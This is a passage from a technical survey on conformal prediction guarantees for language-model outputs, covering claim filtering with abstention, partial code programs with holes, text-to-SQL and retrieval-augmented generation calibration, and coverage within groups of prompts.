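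Abstaining has a probability of 10% before any filtering, and the 20 responses share the other 90% equally. Suppose five responses pass the threshold and one of them contains a false claim. The five together have 0.9 × 5/20 = 22.5% of the original probability, so after rescaling, the system abstains with probability 10/32.5, or 31%. It returns the response with the false claim with probability 4.5/32.5, or 14%.

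Raising the threshold can increase this second probability, because it may remove a correct response before an incorrect one. Conformal risk control requires a quantity that never increases with the threshold, so for each calibration prompt Emmenegger and colleagues use the highest value that the probability takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. They then choose the lowest threshold at which the average of these values, with the usual correction for the new prompt, is at most α. The chance of returning a response with a false claim is then at most α, with abstentions counted as successes.

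On MATH, the solutions this method returned were complete more often than filtered ones, and the share that were complete rose as the correctness target became stricter. The biographies it returned contained more claims than filtered ones and a judge model rated them as more helpful, but slightly fewer were entirely correct. When the average rating included abstentions, filtering scored higher, because the judge rated a heavily cut biography above "I don't know". Emmenegger and colleagues did not test whether human readers would agree with the judge's ratings.

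## Proofs and tests for computer programs with uncertain parts left blank

A computer program usually won't run after a doubtful line is deleted, although a biography stays readable without a doubtful claim. Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, instead replace the doubtful parts of a program with visible blanks. The programmer gets one program with gaps, and the guarantee is that they can be filled in to produce the correct program.

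### Why not list whole programs

If a model is unsure about ten details, each with two plausible versions, there are 1,024 nearly identical programs to list. A short list of the most likely programs doesn't help much either. For the two models that Khakhar and colleagues tested, the top program matched the reference on about 70% of database queries and 74% of Python problems, and adding the next most likely programs raised these figures only slightly.

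A partial program has holes, written `??`, in place of some of its code. It stands for every complete program that results from filling each hole with code the language's grammar allows. For example, `print([??])` stands for a command to print any list, so a single line can represent an infinite prediction set.

The method removes only whole subtrees of the program's syntax tree, a diagram of which pieces of code sit inside which others. A subtree is a node, such as a statement, a list or a single number, and everything below it. Removing whole subtrees avoids confusing holes like the one in `print([??)`, where a bracket never closes. The user limits how many holes a program can have.

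### Choosing what to remove

The method has four steps.

1. Generate the model's most likely program and parse it into a tree.
2. Score each leaf of the tree as −log p, where p is the model's probability for that piece of code. Unlikely code gets a high score. The program's total is the sum of these scores.
3. For each of a list of candidate thresholds, find the least code to remove so that the total for the rest is no higher than the threshold.
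4. Run this on the calibration set, and count how often the partial program fails to contain the reference program. Choose the highest threshold that keeps the count within a binomial limit.

Suppose a teacher asks for the average of the passing marks, and the model writes:

```
def average_pass(marks):
    passed = [m for m in marks if m >= 50]
    return sum(passed) / len(passed)
```

The teacher never stated the pass mark, so the model gives `50` a probability of only 30%, for a score of 1.2. Say that the rest of the comparison `m >= 50` scores 0.1 and all the other code scores 0.4, for a total of 1.7. If the calibrated threshold is 0.6 and the limit is one hole, the method has to remove at least 1.1, and the smallest piece that achieves this is the number:

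```
def average_pass(marks):
    passed = [m for m in marks if m >= ??]
    return sum(passed) / len(passed)
```

If the reference program uses 60, the partial program contains it. A threshold of 0.4 would remove the whole comparison and leave `if ??`, which would also cover a reference that uses `m > 60`.

A solver handles step 3 as an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for whether to remove each node. Khakhar and colleagues also require the partial programs to be nested, so any code removed at one threshold stays removed at every lower one. Lowering the threshold therefore never adds failures, and the user can try many thresholds without correcting for multiple tests, as with the number of samples in SAFER. This gives a two-level guarantee. With 200 calibration programs, α = 10% and δ = 1%, the chosen threshold may fail on at most ten of them.

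The experiments used PICARD, which writes queries in the database language SQL, and Codex, an early OpenAI code model, both from 2021. Coverage was above the target at every error level, but at α = 15% the method removed about 45% of the nodes from SQL queries and 55% from Python programs. A simpler version that repeatedly cut the least likely node removed about ten percentage points more. Only about 30% of the top SQL queries were wrong, so even blanking all of those completely would account for only 30 of the 45 points, and the method must have removed a good deal of correct code too. Allowing more than one hole made little difference, which suggests that most errors were confined to one part of the program.

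### Other kinds of structured answer

*Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) extends the idea to any answers that the user can arrange in a graph from general to specific. For example, "gymnastic apparatus" sits above "balance beam" in a graph of image labels, and 2015–2019 sits above each of its five years in a graph of dates. The method returns a set of at most m nodes that covers as few specific answers as possible while its total probability reaches a calibrated threshold.

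One test question asked when a building called 7 Lincoln Square was completed. The correct answer was 1979. At α = 10% with one interval allowed, the method returned 1979–2019, which is easy to read but covers 41 years. With up to four intervals, it returned 1979, 1997, 2007 and 2015–2019, a total of eight years.

Zhang and colleagues drop the nesting requirement, so the best choice at one threshold doesn't have to contain the best choice at another, and the number of failures can rise and fall as the threshold changes. They handle this with fixed-sequence testing, starting from the most cautious threshold, which gives a two-level guarantee. They also state a marginal guarantee, which is less secure. Its proof only cites *Learn then Test*, which gives a two-level guarantee, and the printed rule allows ten failures among 99 calibration examples at α = 10%, while split conformal prediction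 allows nine.

In tests with Llama-3.1-70B on 262 questions about years, average coverage met the target under both guarantees. At almost every setting, the sets were smaller than those from a nested version. Zhang and colleagues report similar trends on four other tasks, including one where GPT-4o mini completed short Python programs.

### Accepting any program that works

These methods count a partial program as a success only if it contains one particular reference program, but different programs can do the same thing. In one of Khakhar and colleagues' examples, the model's query grouped its results by `t2.stadium_id`, while the reference used `t1.stadium_id`. The query had already matched the two tables on that column, so both versions give the same groups. The partial program still needed a hole there to contain the reference.

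Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, change the success condition. For each calibration problem, they sample 20 more programs from the model, run them on its test cases and add those that pass to the list of correct answers. A partial program succeeds if it contains at least one program on the list. They also drop nesting, which lets the solver find the smallest removal separately at each threshold, and calibrate with *Learn then Test*. The guarantee still has two levels. Their p-value includes an extra factor of about 2.7 that yes-or-no losses don't need. With 200 problems and α and δ both at 10%, this factor lowers the number of failures allowed from 14 to 12, so the method removes more code than necessary.

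They tested three open models of 32 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of Python problems: HumanEval, MBPP and the introductory part of APPS. Average coverage met the target throughout. At α = 15%, the method removed 24.5% less code on MBPP and 20.3% less on APPS than the best earlier method. But at α = 10% on MBPP, it still removed 82.3% of the nodes to reach 92.1% coverage. A programmer may prefer to start again rather than fill in that much of a program. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Khakhar and colleagues tested whether partial programs help people.

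To save computation, Xu and colleagues also tried accepting programs without testing them when the model's confidence was high enough. This puts some wrong programs on the list of correct answers and weakens the guarantee. The table shows their results on MBPP, all for a nominal α of 10%.

| Tolerated share of wrong labels | Coverage after allowing for wrong labels | Measured coverage | Nodes removed | Programs not tested |
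|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | 88.5% | 71.8% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 50.6% | 29.4% |
| 20% | 72.0% | 74.1% | 27.8% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 63.0% | 66.5% | 3.4% | 84.4% |

The partial programs further down the table keep more code but are right less often. The most code is lost at the highest coverage levels, where going from 66.5% to 88.5% raises the share of code removed from 3% to 72%. The proof for this shortcut also assumes that each correct program falls inside the prediction set independently of the others. That is unlikely, because correct solutions to the same problem tend to share code.

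Another problem is that both groups may somewhat overestimate coverage. They check whether every remaining node also appears in a correct program. As they describe it, this check would accept a correct program that has an extra statement where the partial program has no hole, even though a programmer could not write that program by only filling the holes.

### What passing the tests leaves unproved

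The guarantee for generated code depends on what the admission function checks. In *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025), models write logic programs, and a program counts as acceptable if the solver can parse it. The guarantee then covers only syntax, and a program that parses can still encode the wrong problem.

Running the program on unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, is a much better check. Shahrokhi and colleagues used unit tests for their sets of whole programs because they accept any valid solution, such as different sorting algorithms for the same task. But tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. The function for averaging marks divides by zero and crashes when nobody passes. Tests in which every class has at least one passing student would not catch this bug, and the reference program may well have it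 too.

Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, generate many more tests with fuzzing, a computer security technique that automatically produces inputs to explore different paths through a program. They count a program as correct if it would pass at least a chosen share of all the tests the generator could produce. Since they can run only some of these tests, they calculate a binomial lower limit on the true pass rate. The 95% lower limit is 74% if a program passes ten out of ten random tests, and 99.5% if it passes 600 out of 600.

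Their system returns either a program or "I don't know", with a two-level guarantee that bounds the share of wrong programs among those it returns. They tested it with four models and four programming languages and report that it controlled this share while answering a reasonable number of problems. However, even a 99.5% pass rate applies only to the kinds of input the fuzzer produces. The program could still fail every time on an input that the fuzzer almost never generates.

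### Database queries

Several systems apply conformal prediction to models that turn questions into SQL queries. *ODIN* (2025) selects a set of candidate queries to show the user. It calibrates only on questions for which the model generated a query with the correct result, so its guarantee covers only such questions. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) uses prediction sets to detect the points during generation where the model may make an error. Its coverage guarantee applies to these detections.

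Most such work judges a query by running it on a database and comparing the result with that of a reference query. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the guarantee depends on this check. Their system samples 50 queries for each question and groups those that return the same result. It answers with a query from the largest group, or abstains if that group is too small. Conformal risk control sets the cutoff so that the probability of answering wrongly is at most 10%.

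Two queries with different meanings can return the same result by coincidence. The researchers therefore also tested the answers on 24 to 59 extra databases for each original one, and a query had to match the reference on all of them. For two of the four models, SQL experts then judged every distinct answer without seeing the reference query or the automatic verdicts. The table shows the share of all questions that the system answered wrongly, according to each method of judging.

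| Judge | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One database, also used for calibration | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Many databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Human experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The error rate was just under 10% by the labels used for calibration, as the theorem predicts. By the experts' labels, it was about twice that for XiYan-32B. For questions the experts found too vague to judge, these figures use the stricter suite's result. Other ways of handling those questions still put the error rate 6 to 12 percentage points above the reported rate.

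The stricter suite was not a reliable substitute for the experts, because it accepted too many answers from one model and too few from the other. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted, and only about 37% of those it rejected. Part of the reason is that some reference queries are wrong, and running them on more databases does not fix them. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions have a wrong reference query. For example, one question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case and finds nobody, so a model that returns the right number is marked wrong.

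Grouping and calibrating the answers with the stricter suite reduced the error rate, measured by the experts' standard, by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points. Almost all of the improvement came from changing which questions the system answered, mostly by abstaining more often, rather than from writing different queries.

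## Proofs and tests for systems that retrieve documents before answering

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever finds passages related to a question in a collection such as Wikipedia or a company's manuals, and a language model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. The retriever may miss the passage that contains the answer, or the model may have the right passage and still answer incorrectly. If each step fails on 10% of questions, the system can fail on up to 20%, so a guarantee for one step does not cover the whole system.

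### One error budget for two prediction sets

*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) builds one prediction set of passages and another of answers, and divides the error level between them. For 90% coverage overall, each set might get an error level of 5%.

1. For each calibration question, measure how similar the question is to the passage that annotators marked as most relevant. Set a similarity threshold that keeps the marked passage 95% of the time.
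2. Give the model each calibration question with its marked passage, sample 30 answers and group them by meaning. An answer's confidence is the share of samples in its group. Set a second threshold that keeps a correct answer 95% of the time.
3. For a new question, keep every passage that meets the first threshold. Sample 30 answers from each one separately, and keep those that meet the second.
4. Pool the answers from all the passages and merge those with the same meaning.

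The pooled set can miss the correct answer only if the first set lacks the right passage or the answers drawn from that passage don't include a correct one. Each failure happens at most 5% of the time, so the pooled set misses the correct answer at most 10% of the time. This follows from the union bound, which holds even if the two failures are related.

Adding the two error rates makes the guarantee slightly conservative. If the failures were independent, both steps would succeed 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, a quarter of a point above the 90% target. If the same hard questions caused both failures, coverage could be as high as 95%. Coverage can also exceed the target because the model can often answer correctly from a different passage or from what it learned in training. Li and colleagues found that coverage was close to the target when they counted only answers drawn from the marked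 passage, and usually above it when they counted the whole pooled set.

The even split is rarely the best. If the retriever is reliable, the user might give it 2% and leave 8% for the answers. Li and colleagues search for the split that gives the smallest sets on 300 questions, then choose the final thresholds using another 300, so the search doesn't affect the guarantee. At targets of 80% and 90%, the search made the sets about 16% smaller on average. The table shows how many distinct meanings the sets contained with GPT-3.5.

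| Dataset | 80% target | 90% target | 90% target, two-level guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 4.4 | 8.9 | 16.3 |
| Natural Questions | 6.1 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| TriviaQA | 3.7 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| SQuAD | 6.2 | 12.6 | 21.3 |

With Llama-2-7B, a weaker model, the sets for TriviaQA averaged 118 meanings at the 90% target. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it typically keeps around 15 passages and so needs about 450 sampled answers per question.

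The proof assumes that the retriever's top 20 passages always include the marked one, and that at least one of the 30 answers drawn from that passage is correct. Li and colleagues tested only questions that met both conditions. On BioASQ, their retriever found the marked passage for only 75.7% of test questions so, as with other methods that leave out unreachable prompts, a 90% guarantee falls to at most 68% over all questions. The standard of correctness was also loose. An answer needed a word-overlap score of just 0.3 with the reference, so "Lake Erie" would pass when the right answer is "Lake Superior".

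### Bounding the loss for a chosen retrieval setting

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) calculates an upper limit on a RAG system's expected loss, which measures how badly the system performs on average. The user fixes the settings, such as how many items to retrieve and how many answers to generate, and measures the average loss on a calibration set. If that average is 0.60 on 1,000 prompts, the true expected loss is at most about 0.63 with 90% confidence. The user can also test a list of settings and keep those that meet a target, as in *Learn then Test*.

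The loss here is one minus the ROUGE-L score of the best generated answer, so it measures how far the wording differs from a reference. C-RAG also retrieves worked examples of similar tasks rather than factual passages. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about systems that look up facts.

Kang and colleagues extend the limit to prompts that differ somewhat from the calibration prompts. They measure the difference by Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the average loss is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the limit rises to about 0.66 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.74 at 0.2, before allowing for sampling error. In tests where they reweighted the prompts to create shifts of known size, the limit held and remained informative up to a distance of about 0.2.

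That is a modest shift. If half of the calibration prompts were hard, a distance of 0.2 would let the hard share rise to about 77%. But a kind of prompt that was absent from calibration could make up only about 8% of the traffic at the same distance. Anyone applying the method also has to assume a distance, because the distance between two collections of text is very hard to measure.

Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval lowers the limit on expected loss with high probability, but under strong assumptions:

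- The language model is a transformer with a single attention layer, and each example is a single token.
- The model predicts better than chance and pays some attention to retrieved examples that mean the same as the prompt.
- The retriever is better than chance at recognising such examples, and its performance varies little.
- The knowledge base is large enough to include many examples of even the rarest answer.

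Real language models have dozens of layers and read long passages, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Even with an unlimited knowledge base, it guarantees a probability of at most about 90% when the system retrieves 15 examples. The experiments with Llama-2-7B are better evidence, because retrieval lowered the limit on all four datasets and with all four retrievers.

### Retrieved, supported and true

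A guarantee for a RAG system can mean that it retrieved the right passage, that a passage supports the answer, or that the answer is true. For example, if a library now closes at 6 pm on Fridays but its outdated official page lists 8 pm, a system that retrieves that page and answers "8 pm" meets the first two guarantees but not the third.

| What the system does | Retrieved the right passage? | Supported? | True? |
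|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the official page and answers "8 pm" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finds the official page and answers "9 pm" | Yes | No | No |
| Finds only an events page and answers "6 pm" from memory | No | No | Yes |
| Finds a recent news story and answers "6 pm" | No | Yes | Yes |

TRAQ's first set is meant to contain the right passage, and its final set is meant to contain an answer that matches the reference. Matching the reference is close to being true if the references are accurate. Other methods check only whether the retrieved evidence supports the output. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues point out in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that work on hallucinations often conflates factuality with faithfulness to the retrieved evidence.

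A retrieved passage can support an answer and still be false, so the user also needs to know how often the sources are wrong. If at most 10% of answers lack support and at most 3% rely on a false passage, at least 87% are true. Conformal calibration can provide the 10% bound, but someone has to check the documents to get the 3% bound.

### Checking claims against passages

Retrieved passages can provide a better score for filtering claims than the model's own confidence. *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) scores a claim by multiplying each passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, then taking the highest product. It calibrates a separate threshold for each known group of questions, which gives a guarantee within each group but leaves less calibration data for each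 threshold.

At an 85% target on biographies, Feng and colleagues' method removed 8.9% of the claims, while filtering by the language model's confidence removed 86.8%. Better scores may explain only part of this gap. Feng and colleagues note that they could keep nearly every claim at looser targets, because answers based on retrieved documents contained few false claims before filtering.

The score measures relevance more than truth. When the filter was run at a 75% target on a question about how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail, it removed a true statement that no exact waiting time exists. The statement scored 0.231, below the threshold of 0.257. A false claim that differs from a passage by one digit in a date would probably score almost as high as the correct claim. GPT-4o labelled the calibration claims using both the reference answer and the retrieved documents, so the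 labels don't separate whether a claim is true from whether the documents support it.

*CiteGuard* (2026) provides a guarantee only about whether the evidence supports the claims. It gives each claim a p-value for the hypothesis that the evidence does not support it, then limits the false discovery rate, as *Conformal Alignment* does for whole answers. On Natural Questions and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the unsupported share of accepted claims fell from 28–31% to below 10%, and the system kept 86–92% of the supported claims. Limiting the false discovery rate is a weaker guarantee than ensuring that every remaining claim in a response is supported, which partly explains why the system keeps so many claims.

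Both methods look only for support, although a collection can also contain evidence against a claim. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) return one set of supporting passages and one of refuting passages for each claim. A separate model estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts the claim. They record, for each calibration claim, the highest support score among the passages that annotators marked as supporting it, then compute the conformal threshold from these scores. They do the same for refuting passages.

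If the retrieved passages include at least one that supports the claim, the first set contains such a passage with probability at least 1−α. The second set has the same guarantee for passages that refute the claim, and by the union bound both sets succeed with probability at least 1−2α. In one example, the claim was that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gave 40,625 cases and another gave 40,627, so the method put one in each set.

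On 2,000 claims from VitaminC, a dataset built from such revisions, coverage at a 90% target was 92.1% for support and 92.9% for refutation. The support sets averaged 3.3 passages, fewer than half of which supported the claim. On claims with evidence on both sides, both sets succeeded 84.3% of the time, above the guaranteed 80%.

Coverage doesn't make the system's final verdict reliable. With a weaker scoring model, support coverage fell only to 87.7%, but verdict accuracy fell from about 90% to 52%. (Nearly all the claims in this accuracy test were supported ones, so always answering "supported" would have scored over 99%.)

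A small test of the full pipeline shows how much the results depend on retrieval. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 60 questions using a keyword search, and its answers contained 194 claims. The search found no supporting passage for 176 of them, often because the claim was a remark about missing information, yet the method labelled more than half of those 176 as supported. For the other 18 claims, the search found a supporting passage, and the method included one for 17 of them.

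### Systems that choose their own searches

Many newer systems are agents that write their own search queries, read the results and decide whether to search again. *CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide how many documents to show such an agent after each search. It converts the search engine's scores into probabilities and applies the APS score used for multiple-choice questions. If the top documents have probabilities of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% and the threshold is 90%, the agent gets the first three. The paper sets the threshold for 80% coverage using 239 queries, with DeepSeek-V3.2 judging which documents were relevant.

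The agent's training also uses adaptive conformal inference, a method for data that changes over time. The method adjusts the error level after each result to keep the long-run rate near a target. Here the rate is the share of answers with unusually low model confidence, and those answers count half as much in training. The 25% target therefore doesn't limit how many answers are wrong.

On seven question-answering datasets, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way averaged 46.4% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier agent. In a smaller model, removing the adaptive document cutoff lowered average accuracy from 40.1% to 38.9%. Raising the smaller model's retrieval coverage target from 80% to 95% increased the number of documents it received per search from 3.4 to 4.8, but its accuracy on questions that need several searches fell from 32.8% to 23.4%. Zhu and colleagues attribute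 the drop to the extra irrelevant text.

The 80% guarantee is doubtful in practice. DeepSeek wrote many of the calibration queries by splitting up longer questions, while the agent writes its own, so the two sets of queries may not be exchangeable. The agent also receives at most five documents per search, which limits coverage as a sampling budget does. The guarantee applies to each search separately, so if a question needs two searches, the union bound guarantees only 60% coverage for both.

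Calibrating on whole questions avoids the problem with queries. However the agent searches, each question with its final answer is one exchangeable example, as long as the system stays fixed. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) did this for systems that rewrite the query up to twice, using essentially the same claim score as Feng and colleagues. At a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of responses contained no unsupported claims, compared with 56% to 76% without filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left up to 90% of responses empty. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* had also found that strict targets can produce empty answers.

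*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) repeated the test with agents that decide when to stop searching. The table shows the results at a 95% target.

| Model | Dataset | Responses with any claims left | Share of those that were fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36.5% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51.2% | 95.6% |
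| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38.7% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21.0% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60.2% | 94.6% |

Some figures in the last column are below 95% because empty responses count as successes in the guarantee. GPT-6 Luna, the much newer model, left more responses empty than Llama did. Both systems scored claims with the same small embedding model, so a better language model did not improve the scoring. The small calibration sets also made the filter stricter. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 calibration scores, so a single bad response can determine it.

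### When the document collection changes

Calibration treats the document collection as a fixed part of the system. If someone updates the collection afterwards, the calibration scores and the new score come from different systems, so the rank argument no longer applies. C-RAG allows for shifted prompts but also assumes that the collection stays the same, so it doesn't solve this problem.

The effect of adding documents depends on how passages are scored. In TRAQ and two-sided evidence sets, a passage's score doesn't depend on the other passages. New documents on unrelated topics can make the sets larger, but they can remove the right passage only by pushing it out of the retriever's top results. In Jenkins and Cardei's tests, replacing six random distractors with six that resembled the claim left coverage at 92.1% and increased the average support set from 3.3 to 3.6 passages. CAS is more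 sensitive because its probabilities must add up to 100%, so a new document that ranks above the right one can push the right one past the cutoff.

Edits to existing documents can also make the labels wrong. In the coronavirus example, changing 40,625 to 40,627 turns a supporting passage into a refuting one. If the calibration set still listed that passage as support, the system would get credit for returning it.

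Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used conformal prediction to select retrieved passages that probably came from the correct source. This improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets, but they warn that the guarantee doesn't hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the retriever is set up.

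When the collection changes, the safest response is to rerun the calibration questions on the new version. The user can keep labels for unchanged passages, but someone has to label new passages and any new claims in the answers. Reusing a threshold from other data is risky. When Jenkins and Cardei applied a threshold from FEVER to VitaminC, support coverage was 77.9% instead of 90%. Freezing the collection between calibrations preserves the guarantee, but the system will keep giving the library's old closing time.

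## Proofs and tests of coverage within topics and levels of difficulty

A method with marginal coverage can still fail on whole topics, so a user may want a guarantee for each kind of prompt. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that, without assumptions about the data, coverage for every individual prompt is impossible unless the answers are uninformative, but useful guarantees are possible for a limited number of chosen groups.

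### Why coverage for every prompt is out of reach

The strongest form of conditional coverage requires

P(success | the input is x) ≥ 1−α

for every input x and every possible distribution of the data. Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved what this costs when the answer is a number. At almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, the prediction interval must have infinite average length.

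The reason is that the user can't rule out from the calibration data that a new prompt is an exception. Suppose a user filters claims at α = 10% with 1,000 calibration prompts, and consider a narrow kind of prompt that makes up one in a million. There is a 99.9% chance that the calibration set contains none of them, in which case it looks the same whether the model's claims on such prompts are all true or all false. If they are all false, the filter must delete all the claims in a response at least 90% of the time. Because the calibration set almost always looks the same in both cases, the filter must delete all the claims almost as often when they are true. The same argument applies to every other narrow kind of prompt. The user could satisfy the requirement just as well by deleting 90% of responses at random, without looking at the prompts.

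Prompts are text and can repeat, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But few long prompts repeat word for word, so the practical difficulty is the same.

A natural compromise is to require coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of prompts. A crude way to do this is to lower the overall failure rate to αδ. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the method may fail on only 0.5% of all prompts. Even if every failure fell in one group of the minimum size, the method would fail on 10% of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. The requirement applies even to contrived groups, such as an arbitrary collection of prompts on which the method happens to fail.

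The user therefore has to limit which groups the guarantee covers. Barber and colleagues measure how rich a collection of groups is by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the groups can divide up in every possible way. Useful guarantees are possible if this number is small compared with the size of the calibration set, but if it is about twice that size or more, the crude solution can again be the best available.

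### A separate threshold for each group

When the groups don't overlap, the user can calibrate a separate threshold for each one, as Feng and colleagues did for answers based on retrieved documents. This is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument applies within each group, so coverage is at least 1−α for every group, however small.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, apply it to claim filtering, with groups such as types of medical question. They also change the filter so that several language models estimate the probability that each claim is true. The filter then adds claims, from most to least likely, as long as the product of their probabilities does not fall below the group's threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, the products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.86 and 0.52, so a threshold of 0.80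 keeps three claims. In ordinary conformal factuality, a calibration prompt's score depends only on its most confident false claim, so it is sensitive to a single bad estimate. Noh and colleagues report that their method met its coverage targets and kept substantially more claims than earlier filters, but they note that small groups get more cautious thresholds and lose more of their text.

Separate thresholds become impractical when a prompt can belong to several groups. For example, the subject of a biography might be a female athlete from Asia. Two attributes with four values each and three with two values each make 128 combinations, so 6,800 calibration biographies would average only about 53 per combination.

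### A threshold that depends on the prompt

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups by replacing the single threshold with a function g(x) of the prompt's features. They fit this function by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. It minimises the pinball loss, which for a score S and a threshold g is

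ℓ(g, S) = (1−α)(S − g) if S ≥ g, and α(g − S) if S < g.

At α = 10%, a score above the threshold adds nine times as much to the loss per unit of distance as a score below it. Raising the threshold slightly therefore reduces the total loss if more than 10% of the scores are above it, and lowering it slightly reduces the loss if fewer than 10% are. The loss is smallest when the threshold is at the 90th percentile of the scores.

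The threshold function is a weighted sum of features, g(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x). The new prompt's score is unknown, so the method tries each possible value S and finds the function ĝ_S that minimises

ℓ(g(x₁), S₁) + … + ℓ(g(xₙ), Sₙ) + ℓ(g(xₙ₊₁), S).

A candidate answer with score S goes into the prediction set if S ≤ ĝ_S(xₙ₊₁). Gibbs and colleagues give an algorithm that finds this set without refitting ĝ_S for every value of S. If the only feature is a constant, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

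To get coverage by group, the user gives each group G a feature that equals 1 for prompts in the group and 0 otherwise. The weight β_G then moves the threshold for every prompt in G and for no others. At the minimum, no small change in β_G can reduce the loss. Apart from scores that lie exactly on the threshold, a share α of the scores in G must therefore be above it. The fit treats the new prompt like the other n, so by exchangeability its score is no more likely to be above the threshold than theirs. For every group, whether or not it overlaps others,

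1−α ≤ P(success | x in G) ≤ 1−α + (number of groups) / ((n+1) · P(x in G)).

The upper bound also requires scores without ties. With 999 calibration prompts, ten groups and α = 10%, coverage is between 90% and 95% for a group that makes up 20% of prompts. For a group that makes up 5%, the formula gives an upper bound of 110%, which doesn't limit coverage, so the method may be far too cautious with rare groups. A randomised version has coverage of exactly 1−α in every group, but chance affects which answers or claims a user gets.

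For a claim filter, S is a prompt's lowest safe threshold. The fitted function might start at 0.70 and add 0.12 for medical questions and 0.08 for obscure subjects. A question about an obscure disease would then have a threshold of 0.90.

In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues with one feature for every 10 or 20 examples, ordinary quantile regression on the calibration data alone had noticeably low coverage. Their method, which also includes the new prompt in the regression, stayed close to its target. But with as many features as examples, the regression can match every score exactly, and the prediction set then includes every answer.

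Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, use a similar regression for sets of sampled answers. They report coverage near the target at each level of difficulty, with smaller sets than a single threshold gives. In their analysis, the sets are smaller because a single threshold covers easy prompts too often and hard ones too rarely.

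### Lowering the promised probability to keep more text

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied this regression to claim filtering and added two methods that keep more of the text. One of them, level-adaptive conformal prediction, gives each prompt its own error level, α(x). In their example, GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" The filter had to delete almost the whole answer to give a 90% guarantee, but could keep almost all of it at 63%.

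The procedure uses separate data for choosing the error levels and for calibrating the filter.

1. On one part of the data, run the filter at many fixed error levels. For each prompt, record the smallest level at and above which at least 70% of the claims survive.
2. Fit a function α(x) that predicts this level from features of the prompt and response, and set it high enough for most prompts to reach 70%.
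3. On fresh data, fit the threshold by quantile regression, using each prompt's own α(x) in the pinball loss.
4. For a new prompt, show the filtered response along with the probability 1−α(x) that it contains nothing false.

A probability that changes from prompt to prompt is useful only if it is calibrated. When a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on 70% of such days. Cherian and colleagues can guarantee the equivalent for any chosen group G and any band I of issued probabilities, such as 70% to 80%:

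P(nothing false | 1−α(x) in I, x in G) = the average of 1−α(x) over the same prompts.

This requires a feature for each combination of group and band. If the only feature is a constant, the guarantee is only that the average issued probability equals the overall success rate. In a simulation with that setup, the issued probabilities were uncorrelated with the true ones. Adding α(x) as a feature largely fixed the problem.

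Even with the right features, calibration holds only on average across a collection of prompts. A response labeled 75% may belong to a kind of question on which the filter succeeds half the time, if the filter succeeds more often on other questions in the same band. With adaptive error rates, the user also no longer decides how much risk to accept. Noh and colleagues consider these rates unsuitable for high-stakes uses that need a fixed guarantee.

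### Learning how to score claims

The other method from Cherian and colleagues, conditional boosting, learns a better confidence score by combining existing ones. In the medical experiment, it combined four scores: how often a claim recurs in additional responses, the probability the model outputs when prompted for one, the claim's position in the response, and the model's internal probability for the answer "true" when prompted to assess the claim.

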